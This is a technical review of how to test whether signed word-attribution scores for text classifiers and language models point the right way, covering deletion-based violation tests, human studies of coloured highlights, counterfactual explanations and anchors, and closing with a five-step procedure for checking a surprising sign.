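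Another of their comparisons shows that word scores can have good signs but rank the words poorly. Word omission scores each word by how much the predicted class's probability falls when that word alone is deleted, so its scores always pass a violation test that uses the same deletion. Yet for one recurrent classifier of IMDB reviews without Lin-TaSc, changing the prediction required deleting 18% of the words when they were ranked by word omission and only 7% when they were ranked by integrated gradients. The effects of words don't simply add up, so scores with perfect signs can still be a poor guide to which group of words to delete.

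To test u itself, one would delete the word with the largest absolute u in each text and check whether the class margin moves as the sign of u implies. The check should use the margin because readers take a positive u to point to the positive class, whichever class the model predicts. If 30% of the signs were wrong in one classifier, about 70% would be wrong in its reversed twin. An error rate far above 50% would therefore suggest that the whole list is reversed and that flipping it would help.

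### What a single deletion leaves open

The violation test provides little evidence about mild words. In "excellent decent", it would delete only "excellent", leaving the misleading plus sign on "decent" unchecked. The 2% violation rate on Yelp therefore applies only to the top word of each review, and other highlighted words could have a much higher rate.

Checking every word takes one extra run of the model per word, or about 2,180 runs for an average anemia note. A faster option is to sample a few words with large, medium and small scores from each text and report the violations separately for each group.

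The definition also counts any change in the wrong direction, however small, so a rise in confidence from 0.9990 to 0.9991 is as much a violation as a rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Reporting the size of each change would show how many violations matter.

Shapley values and integrated gradients measure average effects, so some violations, including some of the 23% for integrated gradients, may not be errors.

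Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree partly because it isn't clear exactly what an explanation means about the model, and that the choice of measure should depend on how people will use the explanation. Their example is the notice an American lender must send after refusing credit, which lists the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values calculated relative to an approved applicant. Shapley values are averages, so changing one factor at a time would test a different claim.

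The caption on highlighted words could determine which test to use. If the caption means that the model would have been less confident without a highlighted word, the right test is to delete that word alone, and a method that fails this test should not have that caption.

### Texts with missing words

Deleting a word can leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may change because the text is odd as well as because the word is gone. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how much the method of removal matters for seven language models. The researchers kept the 20% of words in each text ranked highest by the explanation being tested, removed the rest and checked how well the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of words and counted how many preserved the prediction less well than the explanation's words did.

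In one example, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" came from a sentence about "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". When the researchers deleted the other words, these two beat 92% of the random sets. When they instead filled the gaps with words from other texts, producing "gorgeous a seductive an", the two words beat only 68%. The filled text is closer to a normal length, but barely more grammatical.

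The differences between deleting words and filling the gaps were sometimes large enough to reverse a conclusion. For one Llama model on an inference task, attention beat 86.4% of random sets with deletion but 42.6% with filled gaps. On long film reviews, the same model's result was higher with filled gaps (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). With deletion, explanations did worse than random sets in 18 of 56 English settings, mostly because gradients gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

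Basu and Chakraborty tested rankings, but comparing with random scores is just as useful for testing signs. Attention on transformers had a violation rate of 45.4%, hardly better than the 46.8% for random scores. Without this comparison, a reader might take the 45.4% for a moderate weakness.

A model trained to follow instructions may also refuse to answer an unnatural prompt, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns. If deleting a word triggered a refusal, the probability of the original answer would fall sharply, and the word would appear to strongly support that answer in a sign test even though it may have had nothing to do with it.

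One remedy is to use more natural replacements. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes edits that change the model's output while keeping the text close to what the model normally receives. Another is to change the training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls scores faithful only if they both predict the measured effects of a change to the input and come from a model whose training included such changes. Few existing models would meet this standard for deleted words, but it would remove much of the doubt about whether a violation comes from the score or from the damaged text.

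### Signed scores for current language models

Since 2022, researchers have moved from small classifiers to language models that generate whole responses. Many methods for explaining these models give signed scores, but most tests of these methods still check rankings. There seems to be no violation rate for current language models comparable to Liu and colleagues' figures.

The method in *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to what such a test needs. It keeps the model's response fixed, replaces the words to be explained with end-of-text tokens and measures the change in the response's log probability. It then divides that change among the words, giving positive scores to words that support the response and negative scores to words that oppose it. The scores always add up to the measured change, but that doesn't guarantee that each sign is correct. If masking two words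 lowers the log probability by 1, scores of +3 and −2 give the correct total, but so do +0.5 and +0.5.

One test masks words in order from the highest score to the lowest. On this test, DeltaTrace had the best results of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks with the model Qwen3-8B. A second test sets all negative scores to zero. Neither test separately checks whether masking a word with a negative score makes the response more likely.

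Other recent tests have similar gaps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes sentences in order of score size. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measures how far the output moves but not the direction, and its explanation method discards negative contributions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) deletes words from both ends of the ranking. With signed scores, deleting from the bottom would remove the opposing words first, so the probability of the response ought to rise.

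Two studies compare scores with signed effects. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calculates infidelity for six models, but uses only seven prompts. Because infidelity squares the errors, it depends mostly on large effects, and a mild word whose score has the wrong sign would add little to it.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied edits to a model's internal activations instead of deleted words. The edits imitate the effect of adding or removing a suggestion in the prompt. For each response, the researchers took the five edits with the largest integrated gradients scores and five random ones, cancelled them one at a time and measured the effect. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. The signed scores were therefore informative,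 but a rank correlation doesn't show how often the signs were right, because adding a constant to every score can change the signs without changing the correlation.

Negative scores need testing because they are so common. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) calculated integrated gradients for 2.44 million tokens, and about half had negative scores. The most negative were overwhelmingly punctuation marks, formatting and function words such as "the" and "of". The paper interprets these scores as resistance to the predicted answer. This could be tested by removing some of the commas and checking whether the model becomes more confident in that answer. Integrated gradients had a high violation rate on the 2022 transformers, which is a reason to check, although those models answered questions about images.

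Testing only the top-scored token would be a poor choice for a chatbot. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found that, on a set of factual questions, the tokens that format a conversation received 36% of the total attribution, while the question itself received 25%. Much of the 36% went to a marker that opens the text and has no content. This marker could easily be the top token, and deleting it would disturb the model without testing the sign of any word a reader cares about. The model's own earlier output received another 29%. When the researchers allowed only the prompt to receive attribution, about half of the five highest-scored prompt tokens changed. Anyone adapting the violation test to these models would have to decide which tokens can receive scores before choosing which to delete.

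## How people read signed highlights and what can be shown instead

Most people see word scores as coloured highlights, so a score with the correct sign can still mislead them if they misjudge the colour. Experiments show that people do misjudge it, and that highlights rarely help them predict what a text classifier will do. Other explanations avoid giving each word a single number, but they also have drawbacks.

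### What people see in a coloured word

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences from online reviews. A stronger red background meant that a word had mattered more to a sentiment classifier. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had drawn the scores behind the colours at random, so ideally only the colours would have affected the ratings.

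Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but ratings also rose with a word's length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured box. They were lower in long sentences and rose gradually during the session. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than milder words of the same colour, which suggests that people also considered which words they thought should matter. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

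Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and time affected the ratings again, and so did a word's position and capital letters. In a third experiment, with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores, word length still affected the ratings but position did not.

The colours of nearby words also affect how people rate a highlighted word. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) used 150 Wikipedia sentences and compared neighbours that form a phrase, such as "ice hockey", with neighbours that don't. With random scores and 64 raters, the difference in colour between a word and its left neighbour affected the word's rating whether or not the two formed a phrase. The right neighbour had an effect only when the two did not form a phrase. With SHAP values and 36 raters, the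 only significant neighbour effect came from right neighbours that did form a phrase. Both experiments found that neighbours affect ratings, but the results differed on which neighbours do, so that part is less certain. Word length also affected ratings in both experiments, but position had no effect in either.

Changing the display can remove some of these distortions. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with a bar chart, word length stopped affecting the ratings. When they instead adjusted each colour to offset the errors they expected readers to make, the drift over time disappeared, but a new distortion related to word length appeared. Most of the other distortions remained under both displays.

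Both studies asked about a word's importance but not about which class it supported. Readers of a signed display must also judge direction, and in Qu and colleagues' study, participants who saw only a confusing word guessed its direction correctly just half the time. If people's opinions affect how strong a colour looks to them, they may also discount a minus sign on "good", but these experiments cannot confirm that.

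### Whether highlights help people predict a classifier

One way to test an explanation is to ask people to predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation this way, on text and tables. LIME helped only with tables. A method that compares the input with typical examples helped people predict how editing the input would change the output. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help them.

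In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 people a more active task. It used two classifiers, a logistic regression and BERT, trained to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants guessed the classifier's prediction for a review, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience described. In the training phase, participants saw highlights and could watch the confidence change as they typed. The test reviews had no highlights.

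No explanation significantly improved the guesses, which were right 53% to 61% of the time, but some helped with editing. The table gives the results on the test reviews.

| Classifier | Explanation during training | Average fall in confidence (points) | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | none | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | its own weights | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | none | 9.2 | 12.4% |
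| BERT | LIME | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | integrated gradients | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | weights of a linear imitation | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | the same weights and a list of cue words | 23.6 | 31.6% |

The gain from the logistic regression's own weights is borderline, since its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 6 points. The gain in the last row is clear. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to copy BERT's predictions on 13,700 other reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them. They showed participants the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. Participants could apply this list to any review, whereas LIME and integrated gradients explained only the reviews participants saw during training.

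Participants did pay attention to LIME's highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most highlighted fifth 67% of the time. But editing the words that LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation.

Signed highlights seem more useful when people see them while deciding. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the same kind of hotel reviews and coloured words red for fake and green for genuine. After a tutorial alone, people judged about 60% of the reviews correctly. With help shown during the task, they exceeded 70%. After a tutorial, signed highlights worked about as well as fuller help. For BERT, signed LIME highlights worked better than unsigned attention weights.

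But these results measure how well people spotted fake reviews, and the classifiers were right more than 85% of the time. A participant could do well by counting red and green words and copying the model's answer, without understanding why any word had its colour. For example, red showed that "Chicago" pointed towards a fake review, but not why. Lai and colleagues explain that people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places.

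The same difficulty affects some newer tests. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a model's output while looking at an explanation of the same text. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed, so they could have added up the contributions. Hase and Bansal, like Arora and colleagues, avoided this by hiding the explanations when they tested people on new texts.

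Another solution is to change the text and ask what the model will do now, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does for language models. A plus sign on a word should let people make a similar prediction about the effect of removing it. The study compared word scores put into sentences with the models' own written reasoning. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the written reasoning was a much better guide to the models' behaviour. The same paper warns that when another language model replaces the human predictor, it can make predictions without using the explanation, so such tests can't establish how people read word scores.

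### The words a decision depends on

A counterfactual explanation is a set of words whose removal changes the classifier's decision. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) also require the set to be irreducible, meaning that removing only some of its words leaves the decision unchanged.

The earlier classifier gave "not good" a margin of −1.5 and labelled it negative. Deleting "good" leaves a margin of −0.5, so the label stays negative, but deleting "not" leaves +2, which changes the label to positive. The only counterfactual explanation is therefore "not", and giving it doesn't require assigning a sign to "good".

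Such an explanation can also reveal a word that a score hides. In one of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples, three features are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. We can think of them as words. The system decides 1 if Y is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, where

Y = A1 + A2 − 2A1A2 − A1A3 − A2A3 + 3A1A2A3

Y equals 1 when only A1 is present, only A2 is present, or all three words are present. Otherwise, it equals 0. The table shows the calculation of A3's Shapley value from the six orders in which the words can be added.

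| Order | Y before adding A3 | Y after adding A3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A2, A1, A3 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A1, A3, A2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A2, A3, A1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A3 first (two orders) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effects cancel, so A3 has a Shapley value of zero and a display would leave it uncoloured. But removing A3 from the full text changes Y from 1 to 0, which changes the decision. Removing A1 or A2 has the same effect, although each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The method lists each of the three words as a separate explanation.

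Removing the feature with the largest Shapley value can also leave the decision unchanged. If Y = A1 + A2 + 10A1A3 + 10A2A3, then A3 has the largest Shapley value for Y, 10 compared with 6 each for A1 and A2. But removing A3 only lowers Y from 22 to 2, so the decision stays the same. Changing the decision requires removing both A1 and A2.

Calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of for Y corrects the score of A3 to zero and gives A1 and A2 0.5 each. But a system with Y = A1A2 produces the same three scores, and in that system removing either A1 or A2 is enough to change the decision. The scores are therefore the same for a review that stays positive while either of two words remains and for one that needs both.

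Finding the sets requires a search, because a text of 100 words has about 10^30 subsets. Fernández-Loría and colleagues adapt a method for documents that David Martens and Foster Provost published in 2014. The method starts with the word whose removal lowers the score of the chosen class most, and keeps extending the most promising sets until the decision changes. It then checks whether removing only part of the set would have been enough.

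One decision can have many explanations. In a simulated lending system with 12 features, one refused application had six explanations and another had fifteen. The explanations also depend on what replaces the removed information. One applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, so replacing the amount with the average reversed the refusal. But the amount was only $123 more than a model predicted from the applicant's other details. When predicted values were used as replacements, the only explanation left was a low income.

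A list of words also doesn't show which word mattered most. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) make this point in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* and cite a study in which consumers preferred importance scores to counterfactual explanations. They calculate a Shapley value for each change within the explanation. In their credit card example, the change in salary gets 53.3% of the importance and the change in age gets 46.7%. These values rank the changes, but they are again averages over the orders in which the changes can be made, and such averaging hid the effect of A3.

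Counterfactual explanations can still contain surprising words. "Not bad" had a margin of +1, and deleting "bad" leaves "not" with a margin of −0.5, so "bad" by itself is a correct counterfactual explanation of the positive label. When a classifier labels a tweet as reporting no drug reaction only because it found no evidence of one, there may be no set of words whose removal would change the label. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore concentrate on decisions that need positive evidence, such as flagging a card payment as fraud.

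### Rules that state their conditions

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give an example of how readers can apply a signed score to the wrong text. LIME gave "not" a positive score in a sentence that contained "not bad". A reader who applied that score to "not good" would misjudge the effect of "not". Their method instead produces rules: the model predicts positive if the text contains "not" and "bad", and negative if it contains "not" and "good".

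Such a rule is called an anchor. The method tests an anchor by keeping its words in place, randomly changing the others and measuring how often the prediction stays the same. This share, called the rule's precision, must reach 95%. The search starts with an empty rule, adds one word at a time and keeps the ten best candidates at each step. Among the rules that pass, it ranks those that apply to more texts higher. Each explanation took Ribeiro and colleagues between a few seconds and a few minutes.

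The result depends on how the method changes the other words. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that the standard software does not follow the original paper's procedure. By default, it replaces each word outside the rule with the placeholder "UNK" half the time. Suppose the invented classifier treats "UNK" as a missing word. For "not bad", fixing only one word gives a precision of 50%, so the anchor needs both. But "not good" is negative with or without "good", so "not" alone has a precision of 100%. The software would return the rule that texts containing "not" are negative, which is wrong for "not bad".

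The original procedure replaces words with similar ones of the same type, so it might expose the error by replacing "good" with "bad". Even then, the 95% applies only to altered versions of one text. The test doesn't guarantee that the model would call "A bad film, not worth seeing" positive, even though that text contains both "not" and "bad".

Anchors can also omit words that the decision needs. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "great" and "cheap", and a review has "great" five times and "cheap" once. The random changes remove all five copies of "great" only once in 32 tries, so "cheap" alone has a precision of 97% and becomes the anchor. Lopardo and colleagues prove that anchors can omit repeated words in this way. For linear classifiers, they show that an exhaustive version of the method picks the words with the most positive weights, after giving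 rarer words a bonus, so the anchor doesn't show which words opposed the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students' predictions of the model's output were 93% to 100% correct after seeing one anchor, depending on the task, and 58% to 98% correct after one LIME explanation. The students could decline to answer, though, and they answered only 25% to 43% of the questions with anchors, compared with 54% to 89% with LIME. Giving fewer but more accurate answers is sensible if people should know when an explanation doesn't apply. But the tasks used tabular data and questions about images, and Hase and Bansal later found no clear benefit from anchors on text.

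### Searching for groups of words

*ProxySPEX* estimates how strongly words interact, which counterfactual sets and anchors don't do. Testing every group of words in a long review would take too many runs, so it masks random subsets of the words and records the language model's output for each masked text. It then trains gradient boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict those outputs. Finally, it extracts the interactions from the trees and keeps the largest.

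Trees suit this job because important groups of words tend to be nested. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one word from an important group were also important. A tree can find one word first and then the words that change its effect.

The original SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find groups of up to five words in a 100-word text, and ProxySPEX is equally accurate with about a tenth as many. Longer texts need more runs, and the tests used between 4,096 and 16,384 for a 256-word review. The fitted approximation predicted the outputs for new masked texts about 15% to 25% better than a model with one score per word. Keeping this accuracy took about 200 numbers, which is far too many to show as coloured highlights in a review.

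The raw numbers are Fourier coefficients, and their signs are also easy to misread because the formula multiplies a group's coefficient by −1 when an odd number of its words are present. For "not good", the coefficient of "good" is −0.25, although "good" raises the margin by 0.5 on average. The coefficient of "not" is +1, although "not" lowers the margin by 2 on average. The pair's coefficient is −0.75, which has the same sign as the interaction. Colouring these numbers green and red by sign would therefore give both single words the wrong colour and the pair the right one. The paper gives formulas for converting the coefficients to Shapley values and other familiar scores, and a display should show those scores instead.

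The approximation also describes texts with about half of their words masked. A group that matters in those texts may matter less in the complete review, which is worth checking by deleting the group from the full text.

A classifier can be run on every combination of words in a short text. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example in the documentation of the shapiq software package, scores the words of "I really loved this amazing film" with DistilBERT. "Amazing" gets +0.16 and "loved" +0.15, but "this" gets −0.02. The example estimates these scores from 50 runs, although six words have only 64 combinations. Running all 64 would show whether the minus sign is a sampling error.

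### Checking a surprising sign

Someone who finds an odd sign, whether on "this" or on "withdrawal", can look for the cause in five steps.

1. Find out what the number is and which class a plus refers to. For a score computed after training, also find out what stood in for missing words and whether the score is an estimate. This step catches misread class labels and numbers whose signs have no fixed direction, such as u in Lin-TaSc or a raw Fourier coefficient.

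2. Compute the word's contribution to the class margin, if the model can be written as a sum over words. In an attention classifier with a linear output layer, this is the attention weight times the gradient of the margin. If "withdrawal" has a negative u but a positive contribution, the other factors in the product account for the odd sign. If many words show the same mismatch, the whole list may be reversed.

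3. Delete the word and record the margin, then put two or three different words in its place and record it again. If the margin moves against the sign of a Shapley value, the score has averaged over contexts unlike this text. If deletion lowers the margin but a substitute raises it, the sign depends on the comparison. In an attention classifier, a positive contribution with a negative removal effect suggests that the word is drawing attention away from stronger ones. A result that holds for several fluent substitutes is more convincing than one from deletion alone.

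4. Repeat the test in several contexts, including the word alone, after a negation and in a few unrelated texts. If the effect changes sign, a phrase or a rule would be a better explanation than a single score. The cause may be an interaction such as negation, or it may be averaging. To tell them apart, try the word next to strong praise and then next to strong criticism. A mild word that lowers the first margin and raises the second is probably being averaged. If the effect keeps the same sign everywhere, context is unlikely to be the cause.

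5. Look at training examples that contain the word. Count how many belong to each class, compare the shares with those for all texts, and read some from each. A word that is equally common in both classes but has a large weight may be a suppressor. If the counts agree with the sign, the reader's expectation was probably wrong, and the examples may show why, as "no problems" did for "problems". They can also reveal a labelling rule, such as one that excludes withdrawal symptoms from drug reactions, or a pattern that holds only under current practice, such as the low death rate of asthmatic patients in intensive care.
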